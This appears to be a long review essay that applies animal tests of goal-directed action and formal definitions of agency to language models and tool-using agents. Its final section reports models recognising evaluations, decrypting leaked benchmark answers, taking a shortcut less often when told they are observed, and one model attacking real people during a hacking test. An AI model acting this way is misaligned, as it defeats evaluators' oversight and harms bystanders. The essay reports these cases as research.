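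Liu and colleagues tested five models in a simulated household (ALFWorld), a set of science tasks (ScienceWorld) and an online shop (WebShop). They used 400 situations in total and collected ten responses to each. The table shows the percentage of responses in which the model acted without asking what the task was.

| | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 81.3 | 36.7 | 94.6 |
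| **DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash** | 72.8 | 41.9 | 96.0 |
| **Qwen3.5-Plus** | 88.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 |
| **Qwen3-32B** | 91.5 | 91.8 | 99.2 |
| **Qwen3-8B** | 98.5 | 91.6 | 92.1 |

In the household, GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 99.7% of responses when the situation suggested a definite next step, such as when it was holding an object next to a shelf, but in only 28.9% when it still had to choose an object or a destination. In some responses, the models wrote that the task was missing and went ahead anyway.

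A person who took over a half-finished job with a book in their hand and a shelf in front of them might also shelve the book, so this may not be a habit set off by a cue, like the pigeon's response to its light. The earlier actions are evidence of what the user wanted, even though Liu and colleagues checked that those actions did not state it. Opening a cupboard is also easy to undo. Buying a product without knowing what the customer asked for is harder to defend. GPT-5.6 Sol acted in nearly all responses in the shop, though not all of those actions were purchases.

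A second experiment by Liu and colleagues is closer to devaluation. They kept the situation the same but replaced the task with a new, complete one for which the recorded action was wrong. For example, a shopper who had wanted the blue version of a product might now want the red one. The researchers trained seven models to imitate recorded runs and tested them at several points during training. In most settings, the models chose the old action more often as training went on. They also gave less weight to the task description and more to the current situation.

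So practice seems to have made these models less sensitive to the goal, as it can with rats. The resemblance is limited because most of the training used imitation rather than reward. But one small model that Liu and colleagues trained with rewards also came to repeat the old action more often. The models in the training experiments were fairly small, so larger commercial ones may behave differently.

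One model correctly wrote that the task was to put two cellphones in the safe, but then put the phone it was holding in a drawer. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder can likewise know what an action will bring about without that knowledge guiding what they do. A tester therefore can't determine whether a model acts for a goal just by asking what its goal is.

Liu and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a training penalty that applied when a recorded response became too easy to predict from the wrong task, compared with before training. The penalty raised Qwen3-8B's average success rate on unfamiliar tasks across the three environments from 42.5% to 47.6%.

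### Hidden targets

Jia (2026), in *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, tested whether models base their actions on the information that should decide them. In each trial, the model chose one of six actions, such as option A, option B, a veto or a delay. Jia set the right answer in advance and hid the scoring label from the model. The right answer changed when the decisive information changed, but not when only irrelevant details changed.

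The main experiment had 57,816 scored records from seven datasets, and in all seven a structured agent scored higher than a version that chose more randomly. In a stricter comparison, Qwen2.5-32B was right 99.8% of the time when the prompt included the decisive information and 3.7% of the time when it didn't. The rest of the prompt and the list of actions stayed the same, so familiarity with the format can't explain the result.

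This is strong evidence that the decisive information controlled the model's choice, but weak evidence that the model acted for an outcome. Nothing valuable followed from a correct choice, and a lookup table could pass the test. In a smaller experiment, the decisive information even contained the code for the right action. When Jia replaced that information with information from another case, GPT-5.4 mini followed the wrong information 95.8% of the time. Jia does not claim that the results show agency.

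### Keeping a goal under pressure

An agent also needs its goal to last long enough to guide its actions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied how far models drift from a goal by having them manage a simulated share portfolio. Each model had standing instructions either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. It then received news articles, and emails from colleagues and investors, with arguments for the other goal but no orders to switch.

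The drift score compares the share of the budget that went to suitable companies with and without this pressure. If a model invested 80% suitably without the pressure and 60% with it, its score would be 0.2. When the instructions simply stated the goal, the four models scored between 0.25 and 0.37 if the goal was low emissions, and between 0.51 and 0.93 if it was profit. Drift fell sharply when the instructions said that the stated goal was the model's only one and that it should ignore the other completely.

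A model that drifted in this experiment may still have had a goal. A fund manager who hears from many unhappy investors learns something about what the fund is for. So a model with the more general goal of serving the fund might reasonably change its investments, and the firmer instructions would tell it not to.

In another version, the model was instructed to pursue profit only until the fund reached a certain size, and then to return to cutting emissions. This is much like devaluation, because profit stopped mattering partway through without a new instruction, and the model had to check the fund's size with a tool. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never made unsuitable investments after the change, even when it had pursued profit for 64 simulated quarters, though it was slightly slow to sell its old shares in the hardest conditions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters.

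Arike and colleagues looked for the cause of the drift by replacing the earlier part of the run. A single filler message of the same length produced little drift, so distance from the instructions was probably not the main cause. When they instead replaced the model's own earlier responses with random text, drift increased with the number of those responses. This suggests that the models were copying the pattern of their previous behaviour, but most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant. All four models date from 2024, and the task was already too easy for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to allow useful comparisons with newer models.

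### When the user supplies the goal

In all these language-model experiments, any goal the model had came from its instructions or from someone else's earlier run. One might object that such a model can't be an agent, because it only carried out a request and the user was the one who wanted the outcome.

However, where a goal came from is a separate question from whether an action depends on it. A cook who makes soup because a customer ordered it still stops if the customer leaves, and switches pans if the first one leaks. The order explains why the cook is making soup rather than stew, but explaining the change of pan also requires reference to the cook's goal. If a model likewise stops when the outcome is devalued and changes its method when an action no longer produces the outcome, explaining its behaviour similarly requires reference to a goal.

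The cook also has a reason for following the order, such as wages or pride. A model might likewise have a general goal of doing what users ask, or it might only have learned to continue instructions suitably. Cancelling the workshop can't distinguish these, because either could make the agent stop checking Lyon. To test for the general goal, a tester would have to make satisfying users worthless to the model, and it is hard to see how a prompt could do that without becoming another request. Further training could, but it might also change the habits the tester wanted to measure.

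Another difficulty is that ordinary planning software may meet Heyes and Dickinson's criteria. A self-driving taxi stops heading for the airport when its passenger cancels, and takes another road when the first one closes. If the criteria are sufficient, the taxi's driving might have to count as goal-directed. Anyone who finds that absurd needs a further condition. The usual candidates are that the system keeps its goal under pressure or that it originates the goal. The table compares what three accounts of goals require.

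| | Pursuing a goal | Keeping it under pressure | Originating it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Heyes and Dickinson** | Yes, through a belief and a desire | No | No |
| **Abel and Ho** | Yes, and it must combine with new knowledge | Partly, since it has to override habits | No |
| ***The why, what, where, when and how*** | Yes, through knowledge of what actions cause | Not specified | Partly, since internal states must motivate it |

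In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) treat goals as representations that control behaviour and combine with what the system learns about the world. They note that researchers usually take goals as fixed. On their account, an instruction in a prompt could give a model a goal if the goal controlled the model's actions. The case of the phone in the drawer is then evidence that one action was not goal-directed, since the model had stated the goal but did not act on it.

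Keeping a goal matters for safety, but it seems a poor requirement for agency. People often abandon goals under pressure and are still agents, while a thermostat holds its setting for years. Some persistence is necessary, because a goal that vanished between two steps couldn't guide the second, but an agent doesn't have to resist every argument for doing something else.

The most demanding condition is origination, which requires the goal to come from the agent itself. *The why, what, where, when and how of goal-directed choice* describes a goal as a state of the external world that the agent's internal states motivate it to seek. *The drive to strive* traces animals' goals to their current biological needs, which is why an animal that has eaten its fill of one food makes less effort to get more of it. A language model has no obvious equivalent of hunger, so on this view a goal that exists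 only in its prompt may not meet the condition.

If originating a goal meant choosing it independently of any designer or experimenter, rats would fail too, because evolution gave them hunger and the experimenter decides when they eat. A weaker condition is that the goal should depend on the system's internal state, but a robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its dock when its battery runs low would meet it. To find out whether the robot returns in order to charge, researchers would again need devaluation and contingency tests. For example, they could disconnect the dock and see whether the robot still drives there once it has detected this.

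## Formal definitions of an agent compared with the animal tests

Suppose the robot vacuum cleaner passes its test by no longer driving to the dock once it detects that the dock is disconnected. Some people would conclude that the robot is an agent, others that the test is too easy. More experiments on the robot won't settle this, because the two sides disagree about what the test should detect. To validate a test, researchers need an account of agency that does not come from the test.

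There are many formal definitions of an agent. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) quotes two computer scientists, Wooldridge and Jennings, who complained in 1995 that the word had no accepted definition. Wong, in *Interrogating artificial agency*, sorts the approaches into two kinds. In an architectural approach, researchers start with clear cases of agents and ask what internal organisation allows them to act. In a behavioural approach, they ask whether observers can make sense of what a system does without treating it as an agent. The animal tests and most of the formal definitions are behavioural, which makes them easier to compare.

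### The intentional stance

Several of the formal definitions develop an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who often used the digger wasp as an example. Dennett described three ways of predicting what a system will do. The physical stance relies on the laws of physics and what the system is made of. The design stance relies on how the system is designed to work. The intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent that will do whatever it believes will satisfy its desires.

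People playing against a chess computer normally take the intentional stance. They can't predict its next move from the voltages in its chips, but they can expect it to capture an undefended queen by assuming it wants to win. Dennett defines an intentional system as any system that people can predict usefully and at length in this way.

If a system counts as an agent whenever treating it as one predicts its behavior, agency can seem to depend on the observer, as List (2025) notes in *Can AI systems have free will?* List proposes asking instead whether there are good explanatory reasons to view the system as an agent. Assuming that a language model writing code "wants the tests to pass" may predict its next step quite well. But assuming that it is extrapolating from text it has seen may predict the same step, so successful prediction alone is not a good reason to prefer the explanation that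 attributes a goal.

### Comparing goals with rules

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the intentional stance into a calculation. They compare two kinds of description of the same behaviour. A device description lists how the system responds to each input. An agent description names a goal and predicts that the system will usually take the best available step towards it. If an observer considers agent and device equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

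P(agent | moves) = G / (G + D)

G is the probability of the observed moves under the agent descriptions taken together, and D is their probability under the device descriptions. Devices include things that are not instruments, such as a falling stone, which nobody designed or uses.

Orseau and colleagues applied the formula to a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. They described the triangle either as a device that could respond only to its last move and whatever was in front of it, or as an agent that was trying to reach one of the balloons and occasionally made mistakes. The table shows how badly each kind of description predicted the moves (−ln D and −ln G), so lower is better.

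| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ran in circles** | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| **Turned whenever it met a wall** | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| **Went straight to a balloon** | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| **Took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away** | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| **Moved at random** | 141.6 | 144.1 | Probably a device |

For the straight route, the difference makes an agent about 940 times as likely as a device. The classification can depend on which descriptions the observer includes. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. It counted as an agent if the agent descriptions allowed for a change of goal, and otherwise as a device.

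A thermostat is a borderline case because "start heating when the temperature is below the setting" is about as simple a description as "keep the temperature close to the setting". Orseau and colleagues contrast it with the policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network only reacts to the current position, but a list of its reactions would be enormous, while "it wants to win" is short. A psychologist would want to know whether the network's moves would change if winning lost its value. Unlike the animal tests, the formula can classify the network as an agent without that information.

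### What if the action had a different effect?

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that Orseau and colleagues consider only what a system actually does. By that standard, a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe could be classified as an agent that wants to stop the water, even though the rock would stay the same if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues therefore define agents as systems that would change their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions influenced the world differently.

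In the paper's main example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The ground is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability *p* and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

| *p* | *q* | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | If it chooses left |
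|---|---|---|---|
| **0.75** | 0.9 | 70% | 30% |
| **0.75** | 0.1 | 30% | 70% |
| **0.25** | 0.9 | 30% | 70% |
| **0.5** | 0.9 | 50% | 50% |

The mouse in the top row should go right. If it is an agent and becomes aware of the change, it should switch to going left in either of the next two rows. The third row is more informative because only the effect of the mouse's choice has changed. The cheese is still probably on the right, but a mouse that headed for the side where the cheese was more likely to be would usually miss it.

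This closely resembles contingency degradation, in which an experimenter breaks the link between an action and its result. The usual measure of that link, ΔP, is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 in the top row and zero in the bottom one. But a mouse that kept going right in the bottom row would lose nothing, much like the monkey that avoided the harmless trap. Kenton and colleagues assume that agents don't switch without a reason, so this mouse could still be an agent under their definition. However, a rat whose lever presses no longer affect the result has a reason to stop, because pressing takes effort.

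Kenton and colleagues also have a test for whether an agent wants something for its own sake. They would make the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets the cheese, then change how slippery the ice is. If the mouse no longer adapts to the ice, it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. The test with the useless key in the grid used the same idea, since the key had no value once the door was gone.

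Kenton and colleagues' definition differs from the animal test mainly in when the adaptation may happen. A rat has to change its behaviour during the experiment, but Kenton and colleagues sometimes count changes that would have happened while somebody was building or training the system. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, an existing thermostat would keep switching it on in cold weather, so the thermostat is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues count a reinforcement learning system as an agent during training, but generally not the finished program with its learning switched off.

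Language models are hard to place in this division. Their weights are fixed after training, but they may still choose a different action when told in the prompt that a function now works differently. One could describe this as a new policy adopted during use or as the same policy responding to a new input. These descriptions lead to opposite classifications under the definition.

To guarantee that the formal procedure gives the right answer, Kenton and colleagues make strong assumptions, including that agents always choose the best available response. Rats do not always do so. Kenton and colleagues also show that the procedure fails when a human and a robot share a goal, because it attributes all their decisions to a single agent. It might fail in the same way for a coding agent that had fully adopted its user's goal.

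### How well a goal predicts what a system does

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no verdict with a score. They assume that a goal-directed system favours actions with higher expected utility *U*, but not always perfectly:

P(action) is proportional to exp(β*U*)

The number β represents how reliably the system picks the better action. It is zero for a system that chooses at random. MacDermott and colleagues choose the β that best fits the behaviour, then calculate how much better this model predicts the actions than guessing would:

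score = average of [ln P(action) − ln(1 / number of options)]

MacDermott and colleagues add up the scores when there are several decisions in a row. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 on a single left-or-right decision, and one that always does so scores 0.69, the maximum. A mouse that always goes away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. They mention that one could give scores for avoiding the cheese a minus sign.

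They also tested simulated players that had to cross a grid without falling off a cliff. The best possible player scored 37.8 when one square counted as the goal but only 18.9 when four did, since reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence of trying. When the researchers instead searched for the goal that best fitted the player's behaviour, the score stayed high with both one goal square (34.3) and four (35.4), because the player still went to the nearest goal squares.

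That search raises Karnofsky's problem that any set of actions fits some goal. MacDermott and colleagues reduce it by measuring goals over outcomes rather than actions. They warn that scoring a language model on the text it produces would reveal little, because any system that always responds the same way to the same input gets the maximum score for the goal of producing its own actions.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no score of goal-directedness can be objective. They ask whether a mouse in a grid with cheese wants that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. They add that if the grid has no cheese, every route is equally good for getting some. They conclude that a score indicates only how well a formal model fits the system.

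The argument about cheese is weaker against experiments than against passive observation. A researcher can swap the cheese for another food, or feed the mouse beforehand, and see which description of its goal still predicts its route. Such tests can rule out particular goals, but they never identify the goal exactly. The researcher also has to choose which goals to test, and that choice does depend on the observer.

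### How much of its ability a model uses

A low score on any of these measures could mean that a system is incompetent, not that it has no goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare a model's performance with what its own abilities should allow:

goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (full ability − random)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Choosing blocks at random gives 15 cm on average, full use of the model's abilities would give 17.5 cm, and the model averages 17 cm. It improves on random choice by 2 cm out of a possible 2.5 cm, so it scores 0.8.

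The experiments took place in a simulated world with three to five blocks. Each measurement of a block's height was slightly wrong, but a model could repeat the measurement any number of times. Everitt and colleagues gave each of eight models separate exercises in skills such as measuring, listing the possible towers and building a given tower. They then simulated how well each model would do on the four main tasks if it used those skills fully.

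| Task | What the model had to do | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| **Information gathering** | Measure the blocks and build the tallest two-block tower | No model fully goal-directed |
| **Cognitive effort** | Divide blocks of known height into two towers, with the lower one as tall as possible | Several models fully goal-directed |
| **Plan and execute** | Also build the towers, despite random errors and distractions | Two models very high |
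| **Combined** | Do all this without knowing the heights | No model fully goal-directed |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the two models that did so well on planning and execution, were also close enough to full goal-directedness on the other tasks that the shortfall could be chance. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, then went ahead without doing so and built a tower that was not the best one.

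Longer prompts could also have made the models perform worse. Everitt and colleagues checked this with the Gemini models by giving them the separate exercises in one long conversation. The models generally did better on these than on the whole task, so length was not the full explanation. These models are from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

The method is useful for detecting when a model isn't making full use of its abilities, but it assumes that the model has the goal it was given. An ordinary program that measures every block a hundred times and stacks the two tallest would score about 1. A model might also score low because it is pursuing a different goal. Everitt and colleagues mention that developers may have trained models to finish quickly, which conflicts with careful measuring.

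In a further experiment, Everitt and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash "your answer doesn't matter, so why bother", and it built worse towers. By their measure, this response makes the model less goal-directed. In a devaluation test, however, a goal-directed subject should do less once the outcome loses its value. Both readings are valid because their experiment measures effort towards an assigned goal, whereas the animal test measures whether effort depends on wanting the outcome. The prompt is a poor devaluation test, though, because it comes close to telling the model to stop trying.

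### Agency as feedback control

In *Agency and Intentionality*, the psychologist Michael Tomasello (2025) argues that nature cannot prepare organisms for every situation they might meet, so it builds some of them as feedback control systems. These organisms pursue goals, make informed decisions about how to pursue them in the current situation, and monitor whether their actions are working. Econlib's *Cooperation Requires Large Brains*, a review of his book on the subject, adds that an agent changes its actions when it is off track.

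Tomasello, in *The Evolution of Agency*, distinguishes four types of agency in the human lineage. Early vertebrates had goal-directed agency, the first mammals added intentional agency, apes later developed rational agency, and humans came to share agency with one another. Insects are not ancestors of humans, so their absence from this list doesn't show whether the wasp is an agent. OpenEvo's *Tomasello’s Feedback Control Model for understanding the evolution of agency* does include a class of animate actors that are not agents.

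Tomasello's *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents* (2025) suggests that attempts to make AI models more human-like could benefit from studying biological agents and how they evolved. This implies that current systems differ from natural agents in some important way, but not that they have no agency.

Biological brains and coding agents may differ in where the feedback loop runs. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes a view on which thinking in biological brains is inseparable from acting and dealing with the consequences. The parts of a brain that predict are not functionally separate from the parts that control muscles and store memories. A coding agent splits these jobs between the model and the harness, so on Tomasello's account the two together are a better candidate for an agent than the model alone.

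His account is more demanding than the interruption test, since a thermostat responds to feedback but has hardly any decision to make about how to reach its setting. The account doesn't specify how informed a decision has to be, so a tester would still have to choose a threshold.

### Does agency depend on the observer?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that all such judgements depend on choices that the observer makes beforehand. They start with four common conditions for agency: a system must be separate from its surroundings, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt what it does to pursue that goal. To apply each condition, an observer has to make a choice:

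- **The boundary.** If a person is holding a stick, the stick can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings.
- **The source of the action.** Whether a system causes its own actions depends on which variables the observer includes. Kenton and colleagues say the same about their own procedure.
- **The goal.** A broken thermostat that always gives the same output can be said to have the goal of giving that output. The observer needs some rule for dismissing such goals as meaningless.
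- **Adaptation.** A program that always makes the same choice in the same situation can count as adaptive, because its choices vary between situations, or as fixed, because the rule behind them never changes.

Abel and colleagues call the full set of choices a reference frame. They give philosophical arguments that the choices are arbitrary, and leave the formal definition of a frame for later work.

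Abel and colleagues are right that a result means little unless the tester states the frame, but "arbitrary" is too strong a word for the choice of frame. A train's speed also depends on a frame of reference, and a passenger who wants to know when it will arrive has good reason to measure its speed relative to the ground. Someone overseeing a coding agent likewise has good reason to draw the boundary around the components that will run, and to count only adaptation that could happen while they run. Once the frame is fixed, the system's behaviour decides the result. Abel and colleagues also suggest that observers might choose frames by how well the frames predict or explain behaviour.

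### Four cases

The table applies the accounts to four systems. Orseau et al. and Kenton et al. give verdicts on the thermostat, and the remark about the chatbot's own text comes from MacDermott et al. The other entries are inferences from the definitions. The table omits the measure by Everitt et al. because that measure assumes a goal from the start.

| | Thermostat | *Sphex* wasp | Chatbot without tools | Coding agent |
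|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Orseau and colleagues** | Borderline | Device while she repeats herself | Unclear | Probably an agent |
| **Kenton and colleagues** | Not an agent | Varies between wasps | Depends on whether new prompts change its policy | Same as the chatbot |
| **MacDermott and colleagues** | High score for temperature | High score for storing prey | Uninformative for its own text | High score for working code |
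| **Tomasello** | Feedback, but little to decide | Feedback and some decisions | Feedback only from the user | Feedback after each tool call |
| **Devaluation and contingency degradation** | Fails | Untested | Untested | Untested as a whole |

The thermostat fails both animal tests. If the heater is disconnected, it keeps signaling for heat, and if everyone moves out, it keeps the empty house warm until somebody changes the setting. But it can score very high on the measure by MacDermott and colleagues. If it chooses between on and off once a minute, and one choice is always better for the temperature, it scores 0.69 each time, or nearly 1,000 in a day. A rigid mechanism can score this high because the total measures the evidence that the thermostat is not acting at random.

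Whether the wasp counts as an agent depends on which behavior is considered. A short list of rules describes her well while she keeps dragging the cricket back and going in without it. Some wasps eventually dragged it straight in, changing their method as an agent would, although the experimenter had moved the prey rather than altered the effect of dragging it. The closest experiment to a devaluation test used plaster nests, where related wasps brought more or fewer caterpillars depending on how many they had found inside. An extra caterpillar is presumably worth less when the nest is full, but nobody has made the prey worthless and tested whether the wasp stops fetching it.

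A chatbot without tools can affect the world only through its readers. A tester could tell it that the reader's screen shows only the first 50 words of each answer. If the chatbot then puts the main point first, it has adjusted its action to a change in the action's effect. But its training text probably contains many examples of people writing for short formats, so the extrapolation explanation predicts the same answer.

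The coding agent looks most like an agent on the formal definitions, partly because it has more ways to succeed or fail. It can run a test, read the error and try again, which gives an observer much more behaviour to explain. That doesn't show that its underlying model has goals the chatbot's model lacks, since both could use the same model.

### Where the criteria disagree

The formal definitions and the animal tests differ most over successful habits. Lind's simulated crow, which has completed its chain of sticks 20 times, takes nearly the best possible steps towards the meat. It could therefore count as strongly goal-directed under the measures of both Orseau and colleagues and MacDermott and colleagues. But it would keep fetching sticks even after the meat had made it ill, so a psychologist would call this behaviour a habit. The formal measures assess behaviour only in the situations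 they are given, and in familiar situations a good habit produces the same actions as a goal.

The measures can also score behaviour from a devaluation test, such as that of the two imaginary agents that checked hotel prices. After the Lyon workshop was cancelled, each made 95 calls for Oslo and 10 for Lyon. In this example, the candidate goal is to get prices for whichever event is still going ahead, and every call counts as a choice between the two cities. The table gives the agents' scores on the measure by MacDermott and colleagues, first for that run alone and then for that run together with the one in which the Oslo conference was cancelled instead.

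| | Lyon cancelled | Both runs together |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent A, which follows the events** | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| **Agent B, which always favours Oslo** | 0.38 | 0.00 |

The formula cannot distinguish the agents until the tester changes which outcome is valuable. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that their score can change when a system is put in new situations. They suggest that testing behaviour under interventions, as Kenton and colleagues do, might help to distinguish true goals from spurious ones.

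Some other disagreements arise because the criteria apply to different things. The designers of a thermostat can count as agents under Kenton and colleagues' definition, while only the subject being tested can count as one in the animal tests. The animal tests also classify actions, whereas most formal definitions classify systems, so one goal-directed action is enough to show that a rat is an agent, however many habits it has.

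Wong thinks researchers should settle whether a system is an agent before asking which of its behaviours are actions, because a system that cannot act has no actions to classify. Psychologists can skip the first question because few people doubt that rats can act. For software, the order matters less than it seems, because Wong accepts that deciding whether a system is an agent requires some idea of which of its main behaviours might be actions. Devaluation tests on those behaviours would be a reasonable place to start.

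## Why software undermines all of these tests

Animal researchers can usually assume that their subjects don't know what is being measured and that ten animals are ten independent subjects. Neither assumption is safe for software, and the failure of either is a problem for every test described so far. For example, a language model's training text probably contains many descriptions of devaluation tests, which a rat in such a test has never encountered.

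### When the experiments are in the training text

A crow's first trial with a new apparatus is informative because the crow cannot have practised on it or heard how it works. A model may have read the solution, because the papers that describe trap tubes and wire hooks also describe how to solve them, and outsiders can rarely check which of those papers it was trained on. A tester can invent new problems, as Gjerde and colleagues did with their household objects, but this only rules out a memorised answer. It doesn't rule out extrapolation, because a model can use patterns in its training text to predict a response to a situation that nobody has written about. For example, a model can continue sensibly after reading that a workshop in Lyon is cancelled, even if no training document mentions hotel prices there.

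To test this explanation, Schulz and Scheuber propose two checks, which they developed for research that describes language models in psychiatric terms. Their main example is a 2025 study in which Ben-Zion and colleagues gave GPT-4 a clinical anxiety questionnaire. With the questionnaire alone, GPT-4 scored in the range for little or no anxiety. After a story about a traumatic event, such as a car accident, it scored in the high range, and a written relaxation exercise after the story brought the score partway back down. Ben-Zion and colleagues attributed the drop to the relaxation exercise. But clinical textbooks and first-person accounts describe how people feel after trauma and after relaxation, so a model could produce all three scores without any process resembling anxiety.

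One check is to have language models that took no part in the experiment read the same input and predict the measurement, once for a person who has read it and once for a model. At least two models should make these forecasts, and none should come from the developer of the model being tested. A copy of the tested model would share its weights, so a correct forecast might be the same model answering the question in different words. The researchers decide beforehand how close a forecast must be to count as a match, and ask each forecasting model whether it recognizes the study.

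If the forecasts get the direction and size of a change right, the experiment can't distinguish a real state from a continuation of the text. A change that the forecasts miss and that recurs in repeated runs is worth investigating inside the model, but it is not yet evidence of a state, because the wording of the request can also make a forecast miss.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 (70B) all said they did not know the anxiety experiment. All three predicted the direction and size of both the rise and the fall, but not the scores for each condition. Schulz and Scheuber also repeated the experiment on these models and GPT-4o, and all four showed the rise and the fall. The only result that remained surprising was Claude Sonnet 4.5's score, which fell further after the relaxation texts than any forecast had predicted.

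This check is very hard to pass when applied to tool use. Suppose forecasting models were given everything the hotel-price agent read, up to and including the message about the cancelled workshop. They would probably predict that a sensible person stops asking for Lyon prices, so an agent that stopped would not rule out extrapolation. But a real agent would be just as predictable, because people predict agents by assuming that they will do what serves their goals. The forecasting models might also have reached the answer by reasoning about the messages, in which case their success would be weak evidence of what the training text contains. A correct forecast therefore shows that the test was uninformative, but doesn't show that the subject has no goal. Schulz and Scheuber acknowledge that their rule can discard true matches, and nobody has measured how often it does.

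When training has put a habit or a goal into a model's weights, a forecasting model has no input to read. The check is then the told copy, which only reads about the training. But reading about something and going through it can have different effects. Olsson and Phelps made people afraid of a face by giving them a shock after it, letting them watch someone else get the shock, or only telling them that a shock would follow. All three groups reacted to the face when they could see it. When it appeared too briefly for people to see it consciously, those who had only been told about the shock no longer reacted.

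If the copy given the description in its prompt behaves differently from the trained model, the training had an effect that the description did not. This inference holds only if the copy has shown on a separate task that it can use such descriptions. Schulz and Scheuber consider such a difference weaker evidence than a failed forecast, because text in a prompt and changes to the weights may have different effects anyway.

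They also audited 43 published studies, 31 of which described a machine in psychiatric terms. The table shows how many studies met each of their three criteria. One study is missing from the middle row because no alternative explanation applied to it.

| | Met | Partly met | Not tested | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The machine's history caused a change** | 11 | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| **Nothing but a process shared with people explains it** | 0 | 15 | 14 | 13 |
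| **It fits one theory of that process and not its rivals** | 0 | 8 | 35 | 0 |

None of the studies of machines trained on text had used a forecast or a told copy to rule out extrapolation. In 12 of the 13 contradicted cases, a description, an instruction or a change in the input's content was enough to reproduce at least part of the effect. Two language models coded the 43 studies and agreed on how to classify 41 of them, but no human checked the coding. The audit did not cover tool use, but no published tool-use experiment on a language model appears to have included either check.

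### Recognising the test

Developers train models on large numbers of automatically scored tool tasks, so a tool test may look familiar to a model even if its content is new. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs of one test. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost never recognising evaluations to nearly matching their US counterparts within a few months.

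An agent with web access can come across the test while taking it. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes an evaluation of how well models find obscure information online. The test's answers had leaked onto public web pages, and in some cases the model worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

Clever Hans, a horse in the early 1900s that answered sums by tapping his hoof, is psychologists' standard warning about cues in a test. *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) recounts how his owner unconsciously gave him cues to the right answer. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst exposed this partly by having people ask Hans questions whose answers they did not know, which he then got wrong.

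A test for software can contain similar cues. *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024) found that simple features can predict the answers to benchmark questions for language models. In the hotel example, a single message about a cancelled workshop in an otherwise dull inbox is a strong hint that the tester is waiting to see what happens to the Lyon calls. Someone who doesn't know the experiment's purpose could write the inbox, which would help much as Pfungst's ignorant questioners did, but the inbox would still have to include the cancellation.

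An agent's ability to recognise a test matters only if it changes the result. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in evaluations than in comparable situations in real use. Telling an agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured raised its performance substantially if the description was right and lowered it substantially if the description was wrong.

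peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, got a different result from a single added sentence. In a task with a tempting shortcut, Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed, going from 57% to 53%. These results come from a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls them tentative. They may not conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's, because the added sentence gives a vague description of what the benchmark measures as well as revealing that there is one.

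A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. During an evaluation of hacking skills in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the evaluation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. A model's statement that it is only in a test is therefore poor evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

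Pfungst showed that Clever Hans could not do arithmetic, but not that he lacked a goal. A horse that watches its questioner and stops tapping at the right moment may well be acting to get a reward. Similarly, a model that changes its behaviour to suit an evaluation may be acting for an outcome other than the one the tester had in mind, or it may be extrapolating from many descriptions of how people behave when they are watched. To distinguish these, a tester would have to devalue doing well in the evaluation, which is much harder than devaluing an outcome such as a workshop by cancelling it.

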